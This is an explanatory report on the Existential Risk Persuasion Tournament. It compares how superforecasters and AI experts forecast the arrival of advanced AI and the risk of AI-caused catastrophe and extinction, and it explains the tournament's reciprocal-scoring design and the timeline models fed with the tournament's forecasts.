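# Superforecasters and Domain Experts on AI in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

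## What was the tournament, and how did it work?

In 2022 a group of superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, put the chance that artificial intelligence would wipe out humanity by 2100 at 0.38%, while a group of AI experts put it at 3%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed its forecast materially over four months of debate, in which participants could earn money for good arguments.

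The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on various threats to humanity. They forecast the risks from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters, along with dozens of nearer-term questions, and wrote out their reasons for the others to read and challenge. A post on AI risk that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute swaps the two counts, but its own table lists 88 superforecasters who answered the AI risk questions, more than the 80 it reports. The institute's president is Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who has spent his career studying how well people predict. He runs it with Josh Rosenberg and with Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

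In the summer of 2021, Tetlock and Karger applied for a grant to run the tournament. Karger explained their reasons in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). People were widely quoting a table of risks to humanity from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, although the estimates were only his own. COVID-19 arrived at about the same time, and some people claimed to have predicted it. When Karger and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of what experts expected, they found only a questionnaire filled in quickly at a conference and a few scattered think-tank reports. Definitions of AI risk also varied, from people finding AI annoying to AI killing everyone.

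The grant also covered the prizes for accuracy. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that makes grants on AI risk, had not funded the tournament when recruitment began in the spring of 2022. It had helped pay for earlier research on the scoring method, and it later gave the institute a $75,000 prize for the write-up. The funders worried that a question about pathogens killing a tenth of humanity might spread dangerous information, so the institute kept it out of the main tournament and asked it in an unpaid survey afterwards.

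Other researchers have since used the XPT's forecasts, and their conclusions can depend on which group's forecasts they choose. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) used the forecasts of biological disaster to ask whether speeding up science does more good than harm. Using the superforecasters' estimates, faster science does more good unless one places an enormous value on the long-run future. Using the experts' estimates, in one version of Clancy's model, it stops being worthwhile once the future is valued at more than a hundred years of present welfare.

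### The superforecasters

The word "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, the team that Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered in a four-year forecasting competition that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2011. They recruited volunteers online and asked them to assign probabilities to geopolitical and economic questions. Then they picked the 2% who most consistently beat the rest, called them superforecasters, and put them in teams to improve one another's forecasts. According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), the project won easily in a field of more than 25,000 forecasters and also beat the intelligence community's analysts.

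A participant in the project writes in *the forecasting proficiency test* that it takes about 100 questions to separate consistently accurate people from those who made a few lucky guesses, and that the project needed nine months to build up such a record.

The superforecasters' skill is well established, but only for certain kinds of questions. Karger's examples are who would win a foreign election, what gold would cost, and whether a certain country would see protests. Other questions concerned Spanish bond yields during the Greek debt crisis and casualties in naval confrontations in the South China Sea. Most resolved within about a year. Hadshar notes that there is little evidence that the same people forecast well in technical fields such as AI, over long periods, or on unprecedented events. Forecasting human extinction from AI by 2100 involves all three.

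The case for listening to superforecasters anyway rests on Tetlock's interviews with them. He concluded that expertise predicts forecasting success less well than an appreciation of chance and complexity and a readiness to change one's view when the facts change. If that holds for AI, a careful generalist's estimate of 0.38% deserves at least as much weight as a specialist's 3%, but it may deserve less if forecasting AI takes real knowledge of the technology.

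### The experts

The institute had no comparable record of accuracy to use in choosing experts, and Karger admits that nobody has a good definition of "expert". The organisers wrote to people in academic labs, companies and think tanks who had experience with AI, biological risk, nuclear war or climate change, and asked their professional contacts to forward the invitation. They also advertised in *open thread 222* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calling for people familiar with existential risk who could spend about three hours a week on the project for a few months. The notice offered those selected between $2,000 and $10,000. The minimum works out to roughly $40 to $55 an hour over the 12 to 16 weeks that the organisers originally planned.

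About 500 people applied. Two analysts independently classified the applicants by their publications and work history, and when they disagreed, a third person decided after a group discussion. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes this description from the tournament's full report. The organisers admitted experts on AI, biological risk, nuclear war and climate, as well as people who study existential risk in general. They wanted the mix of experts to match the mix of questions, so AI specialists outnumbered climate specialists.

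Each field had few experts. Karger recalls ten or so nuclear experts, and about 30 AI experts answered the questions on AI risk. The institute calls people "domain experts" only on questions in their own field, so the domain experts on an AI question are those 30 or so people, not all 80 experts.

Karger calls the group a convenience sample of experts who wanted to spend four months on the project, and he does not present them as typical of experts in the US or elsewhere. Many had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about extinction from AI is common. Experts also dropped out at a much higher rate than superforecasters, 51% versus 19% according to a commenter on the announcement. The commenter suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, but this is untested. Either way, the 3% figure is the median of about thirty people who cared enough about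 existential risk to volunteer months of their time, so it may not represent the view of the AI field.

The institute also surveyed members of the public, mostly college graduates in Britain and the US, on some of the same questions, but they did not take part in the debates.

### The questions and the four stages

All participants had to answer the questions about existential risk. They estimated the probability of a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and of extinction, defined as the end of humanity or a fall in its numbers below 5,000. They gave estimates for several individual threats and for all threats combined, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The organisers spent about six months on definitions, some of which Karger describes as three pages long, so that people who disagreed about "AI risk" would not just be using the words differently.

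Each participant also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions and could answer more, and some answered all 45. The questions covered topics such as the cost of the largest AI training run, when an AI system would have written three New York Times bestsellers, and what would happen to renewable energy, carbon capture and democracy. Clancy puts the total at 59 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives 172, presumably because it counts each date as a separate question.

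The tournament asked about near-term subjects such as carbon capture as well as extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had explained the reasoning a few months earlier in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Questions that resolve within two years are a hard test of forecasters but have a doubtful bearing on extinction, while answers to questions about extinction itself can't be scored for decades. Karger and his colleagues proposed asking the same people both kinds, so that later researchers could see whether those who did well in the short run had also been right about the longer run. Their hopes were modest, and they wrote that earlier tournaments had suggested the useful people would be short-range updaters rather than long-range visionaries.

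The forecasting went in four stages.

1. Each participant forecast alone, before seeing anybody else's numbers.
2. The institute put people in teams with their own kind: superforecasters with superforecasters, experts with experts. The expert teams mixed the fields, so an AI researcher might work beside a nuclear specialist. Members discussed their forecasts and revised them.
3. The institute merged each superforecaster team with an expert team. The two groups now met for the first time, argued, and revised again.
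4. Each merged team looked at the forecasts and discussions of other teams, and its members had a last chance to change their numbers.

This order helps researchers study persuasion. Participants had already given a forecast alone and another among people like themselves, so researchers can be more confident that a change in the third stage came from meeting the other side than if everyone had started in one big discussion. This works only for the questions on existential risk, because too few people gave both an early and a late forecast on the shorter-range questions for the institute to measure any change. Karger considers this a flaw in the project.

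Participants made individual forecasts throughout and gave a rationale with their numbers, but each team had to combine its members' rationales in a shared wiki. According to another post that Bridget Williams wrote with the institute, the wiki included the strongest argument for the team's median forecast, the case for plausible higher and lower forecasts, and the main points on which members still disagreed or felt unsure. The participants wrote more than five million words. One recalls a team of about a dozen people with mostly anonymous usernames, and found from old notes that a single first forecast about pandemics had taken around 90 minutes. Clancy reports that people typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

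### What participants were paid for

Participants earned between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on their engagement and accuracy. The organisers also wanted to reward persuasion, but only in the right direction, since a prize for persuasion alone would go to the most eloquent participant. They therefore based bonuses on both writing persuasive rationales and accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

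The organizers could pay forecasters directly for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. They put grant money in escrow, to be paid out after those dates under a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they really believe. The best-known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance that two countries will sign a treaty this year scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if they sign and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if they don't. If she truly believes 80%, her expected score is 0.16 when she says 80% and about 0.18 when she exaggerates to 95%.

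None of this helps much with forecasts for 2100. Karger points out that promising people $10 for being right at the end of the century motivates nobody, and that a forecaster who correctly predicted human extinction could not be paid.

If humanity survives to 2100, we will still learn almost nothing about which group judged the extinction risk better. The superforecasters' forecast of 0.38% would get a Brier score of about 0.00001, and the AI experts' 3% would get 0.0009. These scores are practically tied, since a forecast of 50% would get 0.25. Comparing the groups' judgment by outcomes would require many comparable risks, but we can observe only one human species.

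### Reciprocal scoring

The organisers' way round this was to pay people for predicting each other. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, had worked out the method in the year before the tournament. It goes like this:

1. Recruit forecasters with strong track records and divide them into two groups that cannot see each other's answers.
2. Ask each person to predict the median forecast of the other group, the median being the middle answer when one lines up all the answers by size.
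3. Collect the forecasts and work out the medians.
4. Pay each person a prize that shrinks with the squared distance between their prediction and the other group's actual median.

In a made-up example, five superforecasters put the chance of some disaster by 2100 at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 2% and 10%, so their median is 0.5%. Two forecasters outside the group, Dana and Eli, try to predict that median. Dana says 1%, which is off by half a percentage point, for a squared error of 0.25. Eli says 4%, which is off by 3.5 points, for a squared error of 12.25. If the prize is inversely proportional to the squared error, as Karger and colleagues propose, Dana earns 49 times as much as Eli. Both can get their results the same week, without waiting for 2100.

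In the XPT, each participant gave three numbers for a long-range question: their own belief and their predictions of what the superforecasters and the experts in the field would say. The institute paid for the predictions but not for the belief, so a participant who privately thought the risk was 10% could write that down without losing money.

The hope is that people paid to guess each other's opinions will converge on accurate answers. Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday 11/15* argues that if every team expects the others to aim for the truth, the most accurate answer is the natural point on which to converge. It is not obvious that this should work, because guessing opinions can reward something other than accuracy. In the newspaper beauty contest Keynes described, entrants win by picking the faces that other readers will pick, whatever they think of the faces themselves.

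Karger and colleagues qualify this with a hypothetical example. Three people forecast how many will die in pandemics over the next century, and they win a large prize only if all three give the same number. A lazy forecaster would say zero, a quick search might suggest 100 million, and serious modelling would give 500 million. The outcome is stable if all three say 500 million, but also if all three say zero, because in either case anyone who changed their answer would lose the prize.

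To rule out the lazy outcomes, the authors have to assume that at least one forecaster always makes a serious effort, that the others know this, and that everyone expects serious effort to lead to the same answer. Under these assumptions, the others can match the diligent forecaster only by making a serious effort themselves.

The method depends on participants expecting a common answer, which is its weak point when the subject is AI. After months of work the superforecasters and the AI experts were still far apart, and anyone who had read the discussions had little reason to expect otherwise. A participant who wanted both prizes had to enter a low number for the superforecasters and a higher one for the experts, and at most one of these could be that person's honest estimate of the risk. On such a question the payments reward knowing what other people think, and someone who knows that may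 or may not also know what will happen.

Karger and colleagues discuss several ways the method can fail, two of which bear on AI. First, a forecaster may think the other group is biased and shade her answer to match. They reply that people with strong track records have proved well calibrated (events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time), so there is little bias to anticipate. That is a fair reply for elections, but whether the superforecasters are biased about AI extinction is itself in dispute. Second, a forecaster who knows a fact that the other group lacks does better to leave it out of her prediction. Karger and colleagues propose using large groups to address this. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. This works for an article in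 an obscure language, but less well for an understanding of machine learning that takes years to acquire, because whether one person has it is not independent of whether the others do.

The method has experimental support, but on easier questions. Karger and colleagues divided about 1,500 members of the public into three groups and gave them short-range questions with checkable answers. One group was unpaid, one was paid for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, and one was paid for predicting what a set of superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unpaid group. So predicting what forecasters will say can substitute for predicting the truth when those forecasters are good at the question. Nobody has been able to run the same test on questions that resolve in 2100.

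The XPT's best-known figures, 0.38% and 3%, are participants' own beliefs. Karger says that the institute's report mainly uses such beliefs, and that participants were not directly paid for them. Hadshar describes the long-range forecasts as incentivised, but the money depended on participants' predictions of each other. Those predictions serve as a separate measure of skill, and the participants who did best on them tended to give lower estimates of risk.

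### Why medians

The institute summarises each group by its median because the highest forecasts largely determine the average when people differ by factors of ten or a hundred, as they do about extinction. If nine forecasters put a risk at 0.1% and a tenth puts it at 50%, the median is 0.1%, but the average is just over 5%, which is far from all ten forecasts.

However, a median hides an alarmed minority completely. In the same example, it would still be 0.1% if four of the ten had said 50%. The error margins around a median show how precisely the sample estimates the view of the group's middle member, not how unsure the forecasters are. These margins can be quite narrow even when every member is guessing.

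The margins also depend on how many people answered. Eighty-eight superforecasters and 29 domain experts gave a probability of extinction from AI. The experts' median of 3% is the fifteenth of their 29 answers in order of size, so a few different recruits could have shifted it.

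## How much later did superforecasters expect advanced AI?

The median superforecaster expected "advanced AI" in 2060, 14 years later than the median AI expert, who expected it in 2046. Both dates come from a single question with its own definition of advanced AI. The tournament and the unpaid survey that followed it included other questions about powerful AI, and *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines* (Hadshar, 2023) collects the answers. The superforecasters gave the later date or the lower probability every time, but the size of the gap varied widely with the wording.

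The table gives medians, with the number of people who answered in brackets. "All experts" means the AI experts and the tournament's specialists in nuclear war, biological risk and other fields.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% (27–32) | 9% (5) | 3% (12–15) |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% (27–32) | 46% (5) | 45.5% (12–15) |
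| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 75% (27–32) | 87% (5) | 85% (12–15) |
| Date of advanced AI | 2060 (32–34) | 2046 (9) | 2046 (23–24) |
| Survey: AGI by 2070 | 13% (78) | 20% (23) | 25% (59) |
| Survey: transformative AI by 2070 | 3.8% (78) | 15% (23) | 16% (58) |
| Survey: growth above 15% in some year by 2100 | 3% (78) | 5% (23) | 10% (58) |

### The two tournament questions

One question, "Nick Bostrom Affirms Existence of AGI", asked how likely Bostrom was to affirm by 2030, 2050 and 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. AGI is AI that can do broadly what humans can. Bostrom is the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the dangers of AI to a wide readership.

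Making Nick Bostrom the judge avoids a long argument over definitions, but forecasters then had to guess what would satisfy him as well as what AI would be able to do. One team listed "Nick Bostrom Convincing" among the possible obstacles. Most forecasters probably treated the question as being about AGI rather than Bostrom's judgment, because the superforecasters' median rises from 20.5% by 2050 to 75% by 2100, even though he turns 77 in 2050.

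The two groups differed most about the near future. The AI experts' probability of AGI by 2030 was nine times the superforecasters'. It was a little over twice as high for 2050 and 1.2 times as high for 2100. Both groups thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive this century.

The other question asked when the "first unified AI system" to meet four criteria would be "trained, tested, and publicly known of". The criteria were:

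1. "Able to reliably pass a 2-hour adversarial Turing test." In a Turing test, a judge converses with a machine and a human and tries to tell which is which. The forecasting site Metaculus uses the same test in *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, where "adversarial" means that the judges have instructions to ask interesting and difficult questions.
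2. Skilled at answering questions from many different specialist fields.
3. "High competency on interview-level problems in the APPS benchmark." APPS is a collection of programming problems, some of them like those that employers set for job applicants.
4. Able to learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less. Players of this game must make long sequences of correct moves before they score anything, which makes it hard for programs that learn by trial and error.

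A single system had to meet all four criteria, so the forecast depends on when the last one is met. One team expected the second and third to be met sooner than the others. Another thought that nobody would set out to build a system with exactly this combination of abilities. The developers of a much more capable system might not bother to show that it could win at *Montezuma's Revenge*, so the 2060 forecast partly reflects which tests researchers will think are worth running.

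Participants gave a range as well as a middle date. The median superforecaster saw a 5% chance that advanced AI would come before 2035 and a 5% chance that it would come after 2120. For the median AI expert, those years were 2029 and 2100. These ranges span 85 and 71 years, so the 14-year gap between the groups' middle dates is small compared with the uncertainty of a typical member of either group.

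Both groups expected advanced AI later than Metaculus forecasters did. Hadshar judges the four criteria to be stricter than those of the site's "weak AGI" question and looser than those of its "strong AGI" question. When the tournament closed on 31 October 2022, the Metaculus medians for these questions were 2028 and 2040. Even the AI experts' date was six years later than the "strong AGI" median. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong track records, also expected AI sooner. In January 2023 it gave a 63% chance that by 2050 a system would be able to pass an adversarial Turing test against a very able human who could consult experts.

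Three surveys of machine-learning researchers from 2017 to 2019 had produced later dates, putting the even-odds year for human-level machine intelligence between 2060 and 2068. One of them defined this as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a much harder target than the four criteria. The researchers therefore probably expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but how much faster is hard to say.

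### What five or nine answers can support

Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question, and nine gave a date for advanced AI. The median of five answers is a single person's answer, and it can change a lot if one person answers differently.

Neither the group of five nor the group of nine was a random sample of all AI experts. If the five had been, each would have had an even chance of falling above or below the median for all AI experts, so the chance of all five falling on the same side would have been 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. We could then be 94% confident that the median lay between the lowest and highest of the five answers, which would tell us little. With nine randomly sampled answers, we could be 96% confident that it lay between the second-lowest and second-highest.

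Both the tournament and the later survey asked, in the same words, how likely it was that world output would at some point before 2100 exceed its previous peak by more than 15%. The median forecast among AI experts was 25% in the tournament, where five answered, and 5% in the survey, where 23 did. The superforecasters' median hardly changed, from 2.75% with 34 people to 3% with 78. The simplest explanation is that the five tournament experts were unusual, though some experts may have changed their minds.

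The experts' answers to the Bostrom question were also unstable. Their standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread, roughly tripled over the tournament, while the superforecasters' fell by 42%. With only five experts, one large revision is enough to cause such an increase.

The evidence that superforecasters expected advanced AI later than AI experts did is stronger than the evidence for how much later. The median date for advanced AI was 2046 both for the nine AI experts and for the 23 or 24 experts of all kinds who gave a date, and the 23 AI experts in the survey also gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters. But the 9% for AGI by 2030 is weak evidence of what AI experts believed in 2022. The median for all experts on that question was only 3%.

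### What the survey asked, and how the answers conflict

Participants answered the postmortem survey individually between November 2022 and February 2023, without prizes for accuracy. The survey asked for the probability of two events by 2070.

AGI meant a scenario in which "cheap AI systems are fully substitutable for human labor", or in which AI brought about a "comparably profound transformation (in economic terms or otherwise)". The superforecasters gave this a 13% probability, and the AI experts gave it 20%.

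Transformative AI (TAI) generally means AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The survey defined it as a scenario in which "global real GDP during a year exceeds 115%" of the highest figure for any earlier full year. The world economy usually grows by about 3% a year, and at 15% a year it would double in five years. The superforecasters put the probability of this scenario at 3.8%, and the AI experts put it at 15%.

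The survey forecasts are far below the tournament forecasts. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, but in the survey they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070, even though that allowed 20 more years. AI experts gave 46% by 2050 in the tournament and 20% by 2070 in the survey. A straight line between the tournament medians for 2050 and 2100 puts the 2070 forecasts at about 42% for superforecasters and 62% for AI experts, roughly three times what each group said in the survey.

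Part of the difference could come from who answered. The tournament medians barely change when Hadshar counts only people who also took the survey, but the survey medians still include many people who had skipped the Bostrom question.

The definitions differ as well. Someone could believe, without contradiction, that Bostrom will call a system AGI decades before cheap AI can replace every plumber and surgeon. A system could also pass the four tests for advanced AI and still be unable to do most jobs. A superforecaster who expected advanced AI in 2060 and gave a 13% chance of full substitution for human labour by 2070 may just have expected a long delay between the two.

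The answers about growth were inconsistent in a way that different definitions cannot explain. Under the survey's definition, TAI by 2070 and growth above 15% by 2100 are the same event, except that the second allows 30 more years, so it must be at least as likely. Yet the superforecasters' median forecast was 3.75% for 2070 and 3% for 2100, and the AI experts' medians were 15% and 5%. The same number of people answered both questions, so the median for 2100 could not have been lower unless some of them contradicted themselves. A likely reason is that one question used the words "transformative AI", which seems to have led people to picture a technology, while the other asked only about GDP and seems to have made them picture a growth chart.

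The survey also asked whether participants agreed that "AGI will arise within the next 50 years", which in 2022 meant by the end of 2072. About 38% of superforecasters agreed or strongly agreed, although only 26% had put the probability of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more. Among experts, the figures were 61% and 36%. The two-year difference in deadlines can hardly explain these gaps.

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, while the survey was open. It probably did not cause the lower numbers, since an impressive new AI system should have made people expect AGI sooner. People may have answered less carefully because the survey had no prizes or discussion, but this would not explain why the direct questions produced the lower numbers.

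Wording has had even larger effects on other long-range forecasts. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) cites a survey that the institute published in 2023 on human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% among respondents who answered with a percentage, but about 750,000 times lower when the question asked for a "1-in-X" chance and gave examples such as the odds of a lightning strike.

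In the XPT, forecasts of advanced AI varied more with the question asked than with the group answering it. The superforecasters' probability of something like AGI by 2070 ranged from 3.8% to about 42% depending on the question, a factor of 11. The AI experts' survey answers were only 1.5 times the superforecasters' for AGI and four times for TAI.

This makes it hard to say how far timelines explain the disagreement about extinction, where the AI experts' 3% was about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. If both groups had agreed on how dangerous AI would be once it existed, their extinction forecasts would differ only as much as their forecasts of its arrival. That difference accounts for a factor of 1.2 on the Bostrom question for 2100, which leaves nearly the whole gap unexplained, but a factor of four on TAI in 2070, which leaves only a factor of two. The calculation is rough, because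 one can't strictly multiply medians like this, but the range is too wide to justify quoting a single figure for the timeline gap.

### Putting the forecasts into two models

The tournament's participants also forecast factors that determine how fast AI develops: the price of computing, the cost of the largest training run (the computation that produces an AI model) and the efficiency of algorithms. Hadshar put these forecasts into two models that use such numbers to estimate when transformative AI will arrive.

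Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published the biological anchors model in 2020. It works like this:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020. Nobody had such a system to measure, so Cotra used comparisons from biology, including the computation in one human lifetime and in the whole of evolution. The result is a probability distribution over many possible amounts.
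2. Forecast how much computation a leading developer could buy each year, which is its budget multiplied by the computation that a dollar buys.
3. Reduce the required amount year by year as algorithms improve.
4. For each year, add up the share of the distribution that the developer can afford. This is the probability that enough computation for TAI is available.

Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, replaced Cotra's forecasts in steps 2 and 3 with the superforecasters' medians.

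| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Time for that spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the requirement | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

After ten years of compounding, a developer could buy 256 times as much computation as at the start under Cotra's growth rates, but only about 12 times as much under the superforecasters' slower rates. The superforecasters were more optimistic about algorithms, but not by enough to make up for the slower growth in computation.

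Growth in spending affected the result most, and the two sides estimated it differently. Cotra asked what a company might eventually pay for a transformative system, arrived at about $100 billion for a training run in 2040, and worked backwards. Many tournament participants started with the cost of a training run in 2022 and applied a modest multiplier. At their growth rate, the largest run in 2050 would cost about $300 million.

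Hadshar kept the distribution from step 1 unchanged. The tournament had no forecasts of it, and the model is very sensitive to it. Hadshar also kept Cotra's cap on spending, which is 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

With the superforecasters' inputs, the probability that enough computation is available by 2050 is 20%, compared with about 46% in Cotra's estimate. By 2100 it is about 60%, compared with 78%. Hadshar also tried the cheapest hardware, highest spending and fastest algorithms the superforecasters thought plausible, which gave 32% by 2050, still below Cotra's figure.

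Hadshar's post on timelines gives a median date for transformative AI of around 2080 based on the superforecasters' inputs, and the post on biological anchors, published three days later, gives around 2090. The later date fits better with the model's probabilities, which are about 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Cotra's median was 2050 in the original report and 2040 after she revised it in 2022. The 2050 date is the fairer comparison because Hadshar used the 2020 estimate of the computation required.

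The tournament's questions don't exactly match Cotra's inputs. Participants forecast the retail price of chips, but large companies pay two or three times less. The question about algorithms covered only image recognition up to 2030, while Cotra forecast progress towards TAI up to 2100. She expected algorithms for narrow tasks like image recognition to improve faster.

Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* calls the tournament's forecasts of the largest training run "much too conservative" and Cotra's a bit too aggressive. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, which was about 200% a year rather than the 30% she had assumed. The superforecasters' halving time of 1.6 years implies 54% a year, which is closer than Cotra's estimate but still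 much too low.

The research group Epoch released the second model, the Direct Approach, in May 2023. It has the same structure as Cotra's model but estimates the computation that TAI requires from scaling laws instead of biology. Scaling laws describe how an AI model's errors shrink predictably as developers train it with more computation. Epoch set the default inputs by extending historical trends in spending and algorithms. The results do not represent the overall opinion of Epoch's staff.

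Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaced three of these inputs: current spending on the largest run, the yearly growth in that spending, and the yearly improvement in algorithms. It kept Epoch's values for everything else, including the computation required.

| Result | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year for TAI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
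| TAI by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| TAI by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| TAI by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

The "experts" are 14 to 19 people from all the tournament's fields, and only five to seven of them specialised in AI, so the 2052 date does not come from AI specialists alone. The model involves some randomness, and Hadshar averaged five runs.

Spending growth again mattered most. Epoch's range was 34% to 91% a year, compared with 6% to 11% for the superforecasters and 6% to 20% for the experts. Both the superforecasters and the experts were predicting a sharp slowdown. Epoch could use research published after the tournament closed, including estimates of the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4. If Epoch was right that this cost about $50 million in August 2022, the superforecasters' forecast of $35 million for the largest training run by the end of 2024 was already too low when they submitted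 it. That error has little effect on the model's date.

In the survey, superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070. With their inputs, biological anchors gives 35% and the Direct Approach gives 53%. Their slower trends in spending and algorithms lower the Direct Approach estimate by 23 percentage points from Epoch's default of 76%, but another 49 points separate that result from their survey answer. Their forecasts of those trends therefore cannot explain most of the difference. Some of it comes from definitions, since the survey required 15% growth and the models do not. The rest probably reflects doubt about both models' assumption that a developer with enough computation can build transformative AI.

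### The teams' arguments for sooner and later

Superforecasters and experts wrote their team summaries together and seldom recorded who made which argument, so readers can't simply attribute the arguments for short timelines to the experts and those for long timelines to the superforecasters. Forecasts within a team could differ widely. On the Bostrom question, some forecasts were 55% by 2030 and 100% by 2050, based on the argument that only a catastrophe unrelated to AI was likely to prevent this outcome. Others were near zero for 2030.

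Much of the debate was about whether existing methods would be enough to reach AGI. Some participants accepted the scaling hypothesis, which holds that AGI needs no further theoretical breakthroughs, only larger models and more computation. Others expected deep learning to reach a limit, as earlier methods had. One team pointed out that growth that eventually levels off looks exponential at first, and that nobody can tell from the early part of the curve where it will bend.

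Participants also disagreed about whether skill at separate tasks would add up to general ability. Sceptics argued that progress had come in areas with large datasets, and that "most human behavior is not yet digitized". Their opponents cited DeepMind's Gato, a single neural network from 2022 that could hold a conversation, play Atari games and control a robot arm.

Forecasters who expected spending to grow slowly argued that the cost of the largest training runs had stayed around $10 million for several years and that Meta and Google were cutting back. One team calculated that, on the faster trend of earlier years, a single run would soon cost $200 billion, more than any company's budget. Some forecasters wondered whether the recent spending was "just researchers showing off". Those who expected more spending pointed to competition between rich companies and between the US and China, and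 to a possible government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

Participants thought outside events could speed up or delay advanced AI. War might start an AI arms race or stop research altogether, and quantum computing might accelerate progress. Those who expected delays mentioned recessions, legislation and sabotage of AI systems. One participant borrowed an argument from Bostrom that we may be living in a simulation whose operators would not let us build AGI.

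The teams also argued over whose predictions to trust. Those who expected AGI sooner noted that AI had been reaching milestones ahead of schedule, that Cotra had moved her date to an earlier year, and that a Metaculus date for AGI had dropped by 15 years within months. They thought it wise to defer to people who had studied the question for a long time. Those who expected it later replied that enthusiasts had been announcing AGI for some 75 years, that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had made predictions for 2019 that failed, and that Metaculus tended to be too optimistic about technology. Forecasts of AI had in fact been too optimistic over the long run but too cautious in the few years before the tournament. One team thought its members differed mainly because some projected from the models of the past year or two and others from the whole history of the field.

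## How much lower did superforecasters put the risk, and why?

The groups' forecasts of extinction from AI differed eightfold for 2100. They differed by a much larger factor for nearer dates, as the medians from Hadshar show.

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
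| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The ratio of the experts' risk estimates to the superforecasters' shrinks for later dates, as one would expect if the superforecasters thought dangerous AI would arrive later than the experts did. But the ratio is still eight for 2100, by which time both groups thought AGI would probably exist.

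In percentage points, the gap grows instead, from 0.02 for extinction by 2030 to 2.6 by 2100. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger says that the right measure depends on what the forecasts are for. A cost-benefit calculation multiplies the probability by the damage, so prevention is worth eight times as much if the probability is eight times as high. A government that wants to keep the risk of catastrophe below 5% cares about the level, and would have to act on the experts' 12% but not on the superforecasters' 2%.

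Dividing a group's extinction forecast by its catastrophe forecast gives a rough chance that an AI catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everyone. For 2100, this is 18% for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts. The groups therefore disagreed mainly about how likely AI was to kill a tenth of humanity, and much less about whether nearly everyone else would then die. For nuclear war, the superforecasters' forecasts give only 2%. They thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI was five times as likely to cause extinction.

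Other forecasters had mostly given higher figures than the superforecasters. Metaculus put the chance that an AI failure would kill more than 95% of humanity by 2100 at 1.9%. Toby Ord gave a 10% chance that AI would destroy humanity's long-term potential by 2120, which could happen without extinction. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* found that both experts and superforecasters thought a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050. Its definition of such an event differed from the XPT's definition of a catastrophe.

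Hadshar also reports medians for the 20% of each group who best predicted other people's answers. For extinction from AI by 2100, the median was 0.088% among these 16 superforecasters and 0.24% among these five experts. Even the experts' figure is below the median for all superforecasters. If people who are better at predicting others' answers are also better at predicting events, this favours the lower numbers. However, superforecasters beat experts on this measure only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who had often discussed forecasts with one another.

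### Nuclear war, pathogens and asteroids

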